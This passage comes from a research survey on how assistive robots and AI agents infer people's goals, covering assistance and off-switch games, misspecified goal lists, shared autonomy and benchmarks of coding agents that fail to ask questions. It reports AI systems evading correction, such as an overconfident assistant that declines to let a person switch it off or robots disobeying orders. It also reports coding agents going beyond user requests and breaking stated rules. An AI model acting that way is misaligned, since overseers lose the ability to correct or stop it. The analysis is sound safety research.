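| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

People who want the wide shape should start at the side, and people who want the tall shape should start on top. The real robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and completes it. This works for any prior that doesn't rule out either shape, so the person can always get the shape they want.

The imagined robot has to be imperfect because, with this prior, a perfect literal robot would complete the tall shape whatever the person did. Both first blocks would then be equally good, so neither would work as a signal.

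Lazarski and Fisac prove that the method is optimal if each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the best result the person and robot can achieve. In the block example, someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top. But with three shapes and only two places for the first block, at least two shapes would have to share a signal. The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational. If people who wanted the tall shape started at the side by mistake one time in ten, a block at the side would mean only a 71% chance that the person wanted the wide shape, assuming the 20% prior was right.

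Other researchers have objected that this way of interpreting actions depends too much on people meaning to signal. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, and those who want the tall one start at the side half the time without meaning anything by it. The signal-reading robot then builds the wrong shape for 40% of people, while the literal robot does so for 20%. The signal-reading robot makes fewer mistakes only if fewer than a quarter of those who want the tall shape start at the side.

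Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control whether or not they mean to signal, because it responds more to what they do. This is a good reply if people use the robot repeatedly, because someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to start on top next time. Experience would not help someone who wanted the wide shape from the literal robot. The reply is less convincing for people who use the robot only once. They also tested their method with calculations rather than with people.

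### Letting the person say no

An assistant could also announce what it is about to do and let the person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. The robot has a reason to wait if it knows its estimate of what the person wants may be wrong.

Whether it actually waits depends on how sure it is and how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant is about to delete Draft A, waiting takes no time, and the student makes the wrong decision with probability e. If the assistant is right with probability p, waiting saves an average of

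p × (1 − e) − 10 × (1 − p) × e minutes.

The table gives the results if the student makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Probability that A is right | Act at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 99.9% | 0.989 | 0.949 |
| 60% | −3.4 | 0.37 |

An assistant that is 95% sure of its guess waits so that the student can stop it. If it is 99.9% sure, it acts without waiting, because it considers the student more likely to make a mistake than itself. If the guess actually has a 60% chance of being right, this overconfidence turns an average saving of 0.37 minutes into an average loss of 3.4 minutes. The assistant is therefore least likely to let the student stop it when it is wrongly sure of itself, which is when the student most needs to.

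The original analysis of the off-switch game assumed particular forms for the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops those assumptions and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics of its beliefs about the person's preferences and mistakes. This makes the choice easier to predict, but the beliefs may still be wrong.

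In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a related case in which a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about features of the result, such as its cost. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot disobeys some orders and does better on average than one that always obeys.

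The results are very different if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot taxi can take a 20-minute route for $10, a 30-minute route for $15 or a 40-minute route for $20. The passenger orders the middle route because it is pretty, but the robot scores routes only by a weighted sum of time and price. No weights make the middle route better than both others, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

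In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed too often, but still did better than one that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

Milli and colleagues also found a case in which ignoring the prior is safer. A Bayesian robot weighs its prior against the person's orders, so if it overestimates how random the orders are, it relies too much on the prior. A robot that just picks the preferences that best explain the orders avoids this problem because, in their model, misjudging the randomness only scales its estimate of the preferences up or down, and the same action still looks best.

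This simpler robot can also check its own model. It follows a person's first order whenever any preferences in its model would make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it would often have refused, its model was probably missing a feature, so it kept obeying. In simulations, this improved the results when features were missing, without making them worse when the model was complete.

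Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues for an off switch that works even if the robot's beliefs are wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) Carey wants a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify rigorously. The system should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey considers this design feasible. The module can stop a robot that has the wrong goal, but only if the person notices the problem in time.

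### Changing goals halfway

Even a correct guess can become a problem if the person changes their mind. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) tested this with simulated users who steered a robot arm towards one of two coffee cups and could only push a joystick left or right. While the robot was unsure of the goal, these movements sent the arm towards one cup or the other. Once the robot was confident, the same movements adjusted how it would grasp the cup it had settled on.

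Some of the simulated users headed for one cup and then switched to the other. If they switched after the robot had become confident, they couldn't leave the first cup, because no joystick movement led to the second any more. Keeping a small minimum probability on every goal, as Fixed Share does, would not have fixed this on its own, because the users had no way to show that their goal had changed.

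The robot's help can also overpower the joystick. In the method Jeon and colleagues use, the robot pulls the arm towards each cup in proportion to that cup's probability. Suppose the cups are a metre apart and the robot assigns the first a probability of 95%. It then pulls the arm to a point 5 cm from the first cup. If a full push on the joystick towards the second cup can hold the arm only 20 cm from that point, the arm stops 25 cm from the first cup and stays there unless the robot's probabilities change.

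Jeon and colleagues solved the problem by changing how the robot learned what joystick movements meant. During training, they rewarded it for keeping some movements that led to each cup, even when it was confident about the goal. Simulated users could then switch cups. Users who were still learning the controls also did better because they could undo their mistakes more quickly.

### Keeping mistakes reversible

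If a person can correct a robot later, the robot needs to avoid doing anything in the meantime that it can't undo. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a guarantee for robots that manage this. Turner measures regret on a scale from 0, for the best result any policy could achieve, to 1, for the worst. Suppose the person corrects the robot after t steps, and until then the robot can always get back to its starting point within k steps. For any goal, its regret is then at most

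1 − γ^(t + k),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the reward one step earlier. With γ = 0.99, a correction after ten steps and a return journey of five, the limit is 0.14. If the correction takes 100 steps, the limit rises to 0.65.

The guarantee needs no prior, but it assumes that the person can make the robot follow any policy they like and that the robot doesn't resist. It fails if the robot has to make an irreversible choice at the start. Suppose two doors lead to two rooms, each door locks behind the robot, and the person might prefer either room. Whichever door the robot chooses, its regret is 1 for one of the two goals, and no later correction can reduce it.

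Turner also tested robots that received a penalty for changing their ability to achieve randomly chosen goals. In a small simulated grid, a robot could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. Turner gave the robot its true goal after ten steps. The robot with the penalty did better than an ordinary one for 780 of 1,000 randomly chosen true goals. In a second grid, where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better for only 493 of 1,000, so the penalty made little difference to the typical result.

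### A goal and its opposite

Without later correction, any assistant's robustness is limited. Suppose an assistant controls a heater with settings from 0 to 100. The person wants the room either as warm as possible or as cold as possible, and the assistant can't find out which. If the benefit rises steadily with the setting when the person wants warmth and falls steadily when they want cold, a setting of 70 has a regret of 0.3 on Turner's scale if they want warmth and 0.7 if they want cold. A setting of 50 has a regret of 0.5 in either case.

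Turner proves that no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.5 if every goal on the assistant's list has its opposite there too. Reversing a goal turns the best possible result into the worst, so a policy with a regret of r for one goal has a regret of 1 − r for its opposite, and one of these is always at least 0.5. The condition is easy to meet, since it holds whenever the assistant considers every way of assigning rewards within some range possible.

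An assistant using minimax regret would choose the setting of 50, which is a poor result for everyone. A Bayesian assistant that is 90% sure the person wants warmth would choose 100. If the 90% is right, the average regret is only 0.1, but a person who wants cold gets the worst possible result. The theorem doesn't show that either choice is better, but it implies that an assistant can't guarantee everyone a good result just by being cautious.

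Watching the person helps only if the assistant knows something about how people act on their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any goal if nothing limits how irrational a person might be. Someone who turns up the heater may want a warm room, or may want a cold one and be acting against their own interests. Fern and Tadepalli avoid this problem in their limits on mispredictions by assuming that people always accept useful help, so each refusal rules out some possible goals.

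## When the person's goal is not on the assistant's list

Mixing a uniform distribution over the listed goals into the prior guarantees each of them a minimum probability, but a goal that is not on the list, such as the student's new Thesis folder, still gets zero probability. Minimax regret doesn't account for unlisted goals either, because it considers the worst case among the listed goals only.

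The limit of log₂ N mispredictions fails too, because its proof relies on the true goal always staying in the consistent goal set, and Thesis was never in it. An assistant that rules goals out completely at least finds out that something is wrong. If Thesis is inside Courses, the student's clicks on Courses and then Thesis rule out all four listed folders and leave the set empty. An assistant that uses Bayesian updating and allows for slips gets no such warning, because its probabilities always add up to one.

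### Almost certain and wrong

Suppose a robot arm's list contains a cup and a bowl, equally likely at first, but the person wants a spoon on the left and pushes the joystick left ten times. In the robot's model, someone who wants the cup pushes left 10% of the time, and someone who wants the bowl 5% of the time.

| Goal | Probability of each push | Probability of all ten | Log loss (bits) | Posterior |
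|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | 99.9% |
| Bowl | 0.05 | 1 in 10 trillion | 43.2 | 0.1% |
| Spoon (not listed) | 0.7 | 1 in 35 | 5.1 | 0 |

Both listed goals explain the pushes very badly. But each push doubles the odds of the cup over the bowl, so after ten pushes the odds are 1,024 to 1.

The earlier regret guarantees still hold. With two equally likely goals, Bayes' rule has a log loss at most one bit above that of the best listed goal. Here its loss is 34.2 bits, compared with 33.2 for the cup. But the cup's loss is 28 bits higher than that of the unlisted spoon, and the guarantee does not limit that difference.

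More evidence doesn't help when the person's goal is not on the assistant's list. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) studies Thompson sampling when the truth is not among the models considered. If some of the wrong models fit clearly better than the rest, the posterior still concentrates on them exponentially fast, but the average regret per step need not shrink to zero.

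### Fighting the robot

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 people and a real robot arm. People had to pick up an object that stood behind and between two others. The robot's list contained only the other two, so it kept pulling the arm towards them. One participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly worse with this help than without any, and nobody preferred it. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when they steered alone. They could finish only because the robot never had more than 80% of the control. Belsare and colleagues designed the task to be easy without help and hard with it, so the results illustrate a bad case rather than a typical one.

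*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a deadlock. The person wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list of possible goals contained only a tape measure and a notepad that lay next to the drawer. The drawer and the notepad were in roughly the same direction, so the robot helped at first and became increasingly confident that the person wanted the notepad. When the person turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck.

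### Measuring how well a goal fits

A posterior compares the listed goals with one another, but it doesn't show whether the best of them fits well. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, therefore measure the fit of each goal separately. Each goal has a cost function, such as the distance from an object, which lets the robot work out how far the person has strayed from the best route:

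detour = cost so far + lowest cost of finishing from here − lowest cost of the whole route

The robot's confidence in the goal is then

β = (t × k) / (2 × (λ + detour)).

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of separate controls in each action, and λ is a constant that keeps β finite when there is no detour. Multiplying by t allows for the small errors that even a good user accumulates. The robot helps with the most likely goal, but the person keeps a share 1/β of the control, or all of it if β is below one.

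Suppose that after 20 steps with three controls, the detour is 60 for the cup and 70 for the bowl. Ignoring λ, β is 60/120 = 0.5 for the cup and 60/140 = 0.43 for the bowl, so the person keeps full control. Most earlier methods set β to one for every goal, which makes the cup about e^(70−60), or 22,000, times as likely as the bowl. A robot relying on this posterior would take over. If the detour for the cup were only 6, its β would be 5, and the person would keep 20% of the control.

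Zurek and colleagues found the same contrast when they moved a simulated arm straight towards an unlisted goal. The posterior for one listed goal quickly rose to almost 1, while confidence in every listed goal stayed low.

### Known and unknown tasks

They then had 11 people steer the simulated arm with a keyboard. There were three tasks:

- Known goal: move to one of two places on the robot's list.
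- Unknown goal: move to a place that was not on the list.
- Unknown skill: pour out a cup at an unlisted place.

People did each task without help, with standard blending and with the confidence method. Under standard blending, the robot picked the most likely goal and took more control as the arm got closer to it. Zurek and colleagues based control on distance because blending based on the posterior was even less reliable with unlisted goals. People saw an example of the right movement before each task, and the researchers measured how far they strayed from it and how many keys they pressed. People then demonstrated each unknown task five times, the robot learned new cost functions from the demonstrations, and people tried those tasks again.

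With the known goal, the confidence method did about as well as standard blending and clearly better than no help. On the unknown tasks, before the demonstrations, people using the confidence method pressed significantly fewer keys and made smaller errors than with standard blending, and did about as well as they did without help. After the demonstrations, they needed fewer key presses than without help on both tasks, but their accuracy on the unknown goal did not improve.

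Standard blending produced smoother movements in the pouring task, but apparently only because it forced people towards the wrong place and stopped them from pouring.

However, participants rated the confidence method poorly on the unknown tasks until the robot had learned from their demonstrations. Giving them back control had removed the harm, but they did not consider that helpful. The study was also small, and it used a keyboard and a simulated arm, which are easier to manage than a joystick and a real arm.

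### Missing features

A robot can also have the right task but lack a feature that the person cares about, like the taxi that accounted for time and price but not pretty routes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that carries a cup and accounts only for the cup's height above the table. The person pushes the robot's arm to keep the cup upright. The push also changes the height slightly, so a standard learning method wrongly changes its estimate of how high the person wants the cup.

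To avoid this, Bobu and colleagues have the robot compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the height by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else. The robot uses this comparison to estimate the probability that the features it knows about explain the correction. It learns less from the push as that probability falls, and almost nothing when it is close to zero.

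Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. When their corrections involved a feature the robot lacked, the arm ended up significantly closer to the movement they were trying to teach than with standard learning, and they reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the protection seems to have little downside.

A robot can fail to notice that it lacks a feature when one it knows about also fits the person's behavior. In one experiment, people showed a robot how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, it correctly had low confidence in all its explanations. From another, some of the routes also avoided a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. It became confident that those people were protecting the laptop.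 More varied demonstrations would help, but one or two might not be enough.

### Options the person never had

A goal can fit a person's behavior very well and still be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. Suppose an assistant considers two goals equally likely, saving money and getting flashy packaging, and expects people to choose the pack that suits their goal nine times in ten. If it assumes the shopper saw both packs, its posterior for flashy packaging is 90%. If it knew they had seen only one, both goals would predict the purchase equally well and the posterior would stay at 50%. Measuring absolute fit would not reveal this mistake, because wanting flashy packaging explains the purchase very well.

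Freedman and colleagues simulated robots with wrong lists of the routes a person could choose from. In small grids with patches of lava, a simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred what they cared about. For every kind of error, the median loss was zero compared with a robot that had the correct list, and some errors helped. Freedman and colleagues also prove that losses and gains cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must choose the same route from the robot's list as from their own, and each pair of lists must be as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the lists then turns a loss into an equal gain.

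The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's list of the person's options included a better route the person didn't have and also left out some they did. For the other kinds of error, it was at most 0.23. In one example, the person had only bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long routes and lava, when the person actually disliked both.

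Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, which makes this worst case less likely. This is generally reasonable advice, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the assistant mistakenly assumed too many options.

### When a wrong model still chooses well

A goal missing from the assistant's list does no harm if the assistant's offer suits it anyway. Suppose a student wants to open Thesis, but the assistant expects Homework. If both are inside Courses, the assistant is still right to offer Courses first.

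In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) describe a program that repeatedly chooses between two options. Its model assumes that A's reward is always three times B's, but the true rewards are 20 for A and 18 for B. Depending on how often the program has tried each option, its estimates range from 20 for A and 6.7 for B to 54 for A and 18 for B. These are badly wrong, but A's estimate is always higher, so the program always makes the right choice. If the true rewards were 18 for A and 20 for B, the program would still choose A and lose two points every time, no matter how much data it collected. Banerjee and Gopalan work out the sets of true rewards for which a given linear model leads to the right choice despite such errors, and prove that the total regret of two standard learning methods then grows only as the square root of the number of steps.

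The data can also depend on what the program chooses. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, revised 2026) analyses Thompson sampling with two wrong models, using the example of a seller who sets prices. Suppose two shops each have a high-demand model, which recommends the higher price, and a low-demand model, which recommends the lower one. Both models underestimate how much customers care about price in the first shop and overestimate it in the second.

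| Shop and price | Sales predicted by high-demand model | Sales predicted by low-demand model | Real average sales | Better fit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Low-demand | $18.00 |
| First, $4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | High-demand | $28.00 |
| Second, $3 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | High-demand | $13.50 |
| Second, $2 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | Low-demand | $11.00 |

In the first shop, each price produces evidence for the model that recommends the other price, so the program never stops switching and loses $10 each time it charges $6. In the second shop, each price produces evidence for the model that recommends that same price, so the program eventually settles on one, depending partly on luck in the early sales. If it settles on $2, it loses $2.50 every time.

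If one model fits better at both prices, the program settles on that model, and the loss disappears only if the better price is optimal under it. The model may therefore not be good enough even when the posterior has settled, though a posterior that keeps swinging back and forth is a useful warning.

### Adding "none of these"

A Bayesian can add a hypothesis that the person wants something unlisted. For the joystick, this hypothesis might give each of four directions a probability of 25%. If its prior is 1% and the cup and bowl share the rest, the ten pushes to the left raise its probability to 99.5%.

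The robot can mistake a clumsy user for someone with an unlisted goal. In the robot's model, a person who wants the cup pushes towards it 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time. If someone who wants the cup pushes towards it only 40% of the time and in each other direction 20% of the time, each push adds an average of 0.2 bits of evidence for "none of these", which typically overtakes the cup after about 28 pushes. The same would eventually happen with anyone who wanted the cup but pushed towards it less than 47% of the time.

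If the robot knew how accurate this person was, the evidence would favour the cup, but by only 0.08 bits per push. Measuring people's accuracy on tasks with a known goal would therefore help, although the robot would still learn slowly.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act. This problem came up even with ordinary users, most of whom lowered a cup gradually when demonstrating how to keep it close to the table. The robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed several to be reasonably sure what people wanted. Very unsteady users may be the ones who most need help, but Zurek and colleagues likewise warn that they may seem to be doing something new even when their goal is listed.

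### Handing back control and learning new goals

When a robot calculates that the person's goal may not be on its list, it can hand control back to the person. This prevents a deadlock, but the person then has to do the task alone, which may be impossible for someone who can't steer the robot's arm well. If the robot hands back control too readily, it also stops helping with goals that are on the list.

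Jonnavittula and Losey tried to reduce such false alarms by training a separate network to tell behaviour the robot had seen before from distorted versions of it. In simulations, their robot still recognised a familiar task when the steering was very noisy. A rival method, based on how much the robot's predictions varied, hardly ever helped with a task the robot had seen five times. Their robot also learned new tasks from repeated use. In a study with ten people, it reduced the effort of reaching for a cup and opening a drawer after three to six repetitions. It did not make the first attempts easier, though, and this kind of learning doesn't help someone who does a task only once.

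Adding goals to the list makes it less likely that the person's goal is missing, but harder to notice when it is. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more possibilities a robot considers, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit the person's behavior.

A robot can also build its list from what it sees. Belsare and colleagues put a camera on their robot's hand and had the robot treat every visible object as a possible goal. This solved the problem of the object behind the other two, and most people preferred it for that task. But a list of objects doesn't include what the person might want to do with them.

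Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to suggest goals such as "open the oven", and replace the list as the task goes on. The robot collects many suggestions from the model and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops collecting when the estimated coverage, 1 − (goals suggested only once / total suggestions), reaches 95%. With 40 suggestions, for example, at most two goals can have come up only once. Coverage here means the chance that the model's next suggestion is already on the list. The chance that the person's goal is on the list could be much lower, because the model may never suggest it.

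Fu and colleagues therefore add other safeguards. They cap the probability of any goal at 95%, return control to the person if their movements match none of the goals, and give the robot only 10% of the control even when it is helping. Eleven of the 12 people who tested the system preferred it to plain steering and two other kinds of assistance. With it, participants spent less time steering but took about as long to finish as they did alone.

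*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that the top goal suggested by vision-language models often switches back and forth, and that recognising a task doesn't mean the robot can do it. In Fu and colleagues' study, people had to steer through each unfamiliar task themselves the first time because the robot hadn't learned to help with it. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded.

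## How often assistants misread people in practice

The limits on mispredictions rest on testable assumptions about people and assistants. The most important measurements are what people lose from an unwanted offer, how often an assistant misjudges what they want, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. An assistant can do well on one of these and badly on another. A keyboard might slow people down even though it nearly always guesses the right word, and a coding agent might often misread its instructions but be easy to correct.

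### Ignored suggestions are not free

Under the helper-action model, useless help does the person no harm. But word suggestions on a phone keyboard can slow people down, even though people can ignore them and carry on typing. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), people copied out text on a keyboard that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when their probability passed a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better. They also typed more slowly on average, so the number of key presses alone would have been a misleading measure of speed.

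People lose this time because they have to look at a suggestion to tell whether it is good. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text* (2026) points out that phone typists already divide their attention between the keyboard and their text, and a list of suggestions gives them a third place to look.

Counting mispredictions can be misleading, because correct suggestions also take time to read. Suppose that reading a suggestion takes 0.3 seconds and accepting a correct one saves 0.2 seconds of typing. An assistant that makes 200 suggestions, three of them wrong, adds 60 seconds of reading and saves about 39 seconds of typing. Its regret in the helper-action model is three, which is excellent, but the person would have finished about 21 seconds sooner without it.

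The balance depends on the person and on what they want from the suggestions. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had people write captions for images and found that suggestions sped up typing, though less for fast typists, who presumably save less time on each word they accept. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, found that showing several phrases at once gave people ideas but made them less efficient, and that non-native speakers benefited more from the extra suggestions. People who are short of ideas may be happy to write more slowly in exchange for them.

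For code, the best data on time come from ordinary use instead of a controlled experiment. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, programs that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes. Sessions took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines of saved code when the agent wrote nearly all of it, 5.5 when the two shared the writing, and 7.6 when the developer wrote everything. These times leave out coding done outside the session, and developers may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves, so the comparison can't show that the agents slowed anyone down. Still, someone had to read or test much of the code that the developers threw away.

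### Instructions with something missing

Researchers usually measure how often language models misread people by removing information from a task's complete instructions and seeing how much worse the models do. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real software problems, replacing the full descriptions with vague summaries. Another language model played the user and answered the agents' questions using the full description. When the instructions required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full description. The corresponding figures were up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1.

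The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the vague summaries and asked unnecessary questions for 8% of the complete descriptions. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt. Llama 3.1, when strongly encouraged to ask, did so for 94% of the vague summaries and 93% of the complete descriptions, so it barely distinguished between the two.

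*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on travel planning with simulated users who only hinted at what they wanted. For example, a user who preferred direct flights might say that their schedule was always packed. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time, and even the best models discovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. When GPT-4o could recommend several options instead of one, it included an acceptable option for 73% of the bookings instead of 36%, but it uncovered only 15% of the user's preferences instead of 27%. It probably improved by making more guesses, as FolderPredictor does with its three shortcuts, and not by understanding people better.

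Newer models have replaced all of these, but they show the same weakness in tests. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions in its instructions. An agent usually notices these only after starting work, and can't resolve them without asking. The table shows how many tasks each model completed within three attempts, and how many of the gaps it asked about.

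| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must decide when to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must decide when to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

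The completion rates make the models look worse at reading people than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would complete only 41% of tasks. Trinh and colleagues also discarded any task that models could often complete without asking. The share of gaps that a model asked about is therefore more informative, but it is still low. Only 26% to 57% of the questions were relevant to a gap, depending on the model and the type of task. Models do seem able to learn to ask better questions, since a smaller model that Trinh and colleagues trained to do so also completed more tasks.

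### Goals, context and rules

How a model handles incomplete instructions depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks by making the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), for 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded if it finished the task without breaking any of the original rules, even those removed from its instructions.

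| What was unclear | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 77% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| Goal, missing | 14% | 13% | 37% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| Context, missing | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules, ambiguous | 72% | 34% | 37% |
| Rules, missing | 78% | 0% | 3% |

The agents got no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by taking each run in which an agent had asked something and replacing its result with that agent's average on the complete version of the task. This is generous, because it assumes that one question recovers everything that was missing. Even so, questions would have helped much more with missing goals than with missing rules. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish the job without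 noticing that a rule was missing. Whether this counts as misreading the person is debatable, since they never stated the rule, but they still get a result they didn't want.

Models that were good at carrying out a task were not necessarily good at working out what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models tested when instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth when they were incomplete. (The test did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 series.) How often agents asked questions also depended partly on the harness. They asked in 27% of incomplete tasks in one harness, but in only 9% to 11% in the other three.

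The act-or-ask calculation implies that an assistant should need more certainty before acting when a mistake would be worse. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested agents on instructions for managing servers and software releases, found that they barely responded to the amount of harm at stake. On shared systems, they went beyond the user's request in 60% to 77% of cases. The main cause was uncertainty about which system the user meant. Vague wording about the purpose mattered less when there was only one possible target.

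### Misreadings in everyday use

Researchers remove information on purpose in these tests, so the results don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done, and checked samples by hand. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 27% involved misreading what the developer wanted, or about one misreading for every five sessions. The most common problem, at 38%, was breaking a rule the developer had stated explicitly.

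One misreading in five sessions is probably an underestimate, because developers often fix a mistake without commenting on it. On the other hand, not every objection is evidence of misreading. Baumann and colleagues found that developers using the agent Claude Code interrupted it or pushed back after half of their prompts. But this count includes reports that the code didn't work, and Baumann and colleagues still judged most sessions largely successful. Anyone quoting a misreading rate should therefore say what they counted.

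Tang and colleagues found that 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust, 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Coding therefore looks fairly close to the helper-action model, but mainly because developers were watching. In the few episodes where the log recorded how the problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted only 3% of the time. The number of episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, although the agents and the tasks also changed.

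*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* and found that 56% began with instructions that left out something important. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions from the project and the work so far. For the other 48%, even an agent that read instructions perfectly would have had to ask, make a lucky guess or wait for the user to correct it.

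Agents rarely ask for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to do so in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it slightly more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses the company's own data on the same product, gives a more favourable picture. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The two datasets cover different users, and Anthropic's count includes stops that have little to do with understanding the person. Claude Code offered a choice between approaches in about 35% of stops, requested passwords or other access in 12%, and sought to clarify a vague request in only 13%.

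Claude Code asks questions more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The same data give some support to models in which goals change during a task, since 5% of users' interruptions were to change the requirements.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

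An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the guesses it makes with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signs of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states, and its behaviour. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. The studies of clarifying questions measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether an agent that failed to ask was sure of its guess or acted despite doubts.

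Few studies test how well a model's probabilities predict what a particular person wants. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) comes close. It had two general-purpose language models predict whether users would like or dislike comments written in Luxembourgish, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Both models often gave high probabilities to wrong predictions. A simple statistical baseline was more accurate and better calibrated than either model. Training the models on the task greatly reduced their calibration error.

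This suggests that a language model's untrained expectations can be a poor prior over people's goals, and that data about those people can improve it considerably. But the test is narrow, because liking a comment is much simpler than wanting a piece of software, and models may know less about Luxembourgish readers than about most other groups.

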